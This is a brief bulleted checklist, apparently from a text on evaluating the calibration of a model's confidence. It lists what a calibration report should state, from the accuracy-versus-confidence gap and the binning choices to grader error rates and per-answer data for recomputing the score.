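- the accuracy, the mean confidence and the difference between them, with a confidence interval
- the calibration estimator, whether it uses absolute or squared gaps, and the number and type of bins, including how it treats tied confidences
- the null value, simulated from the model's own confidences
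- an upper confidence limit, if the report claims good calibration, or a paired interval, if it compares models
- the grading method and its error rates on a sample checked by people
- the confidence and the mark for every answer, so that others can recompute the score
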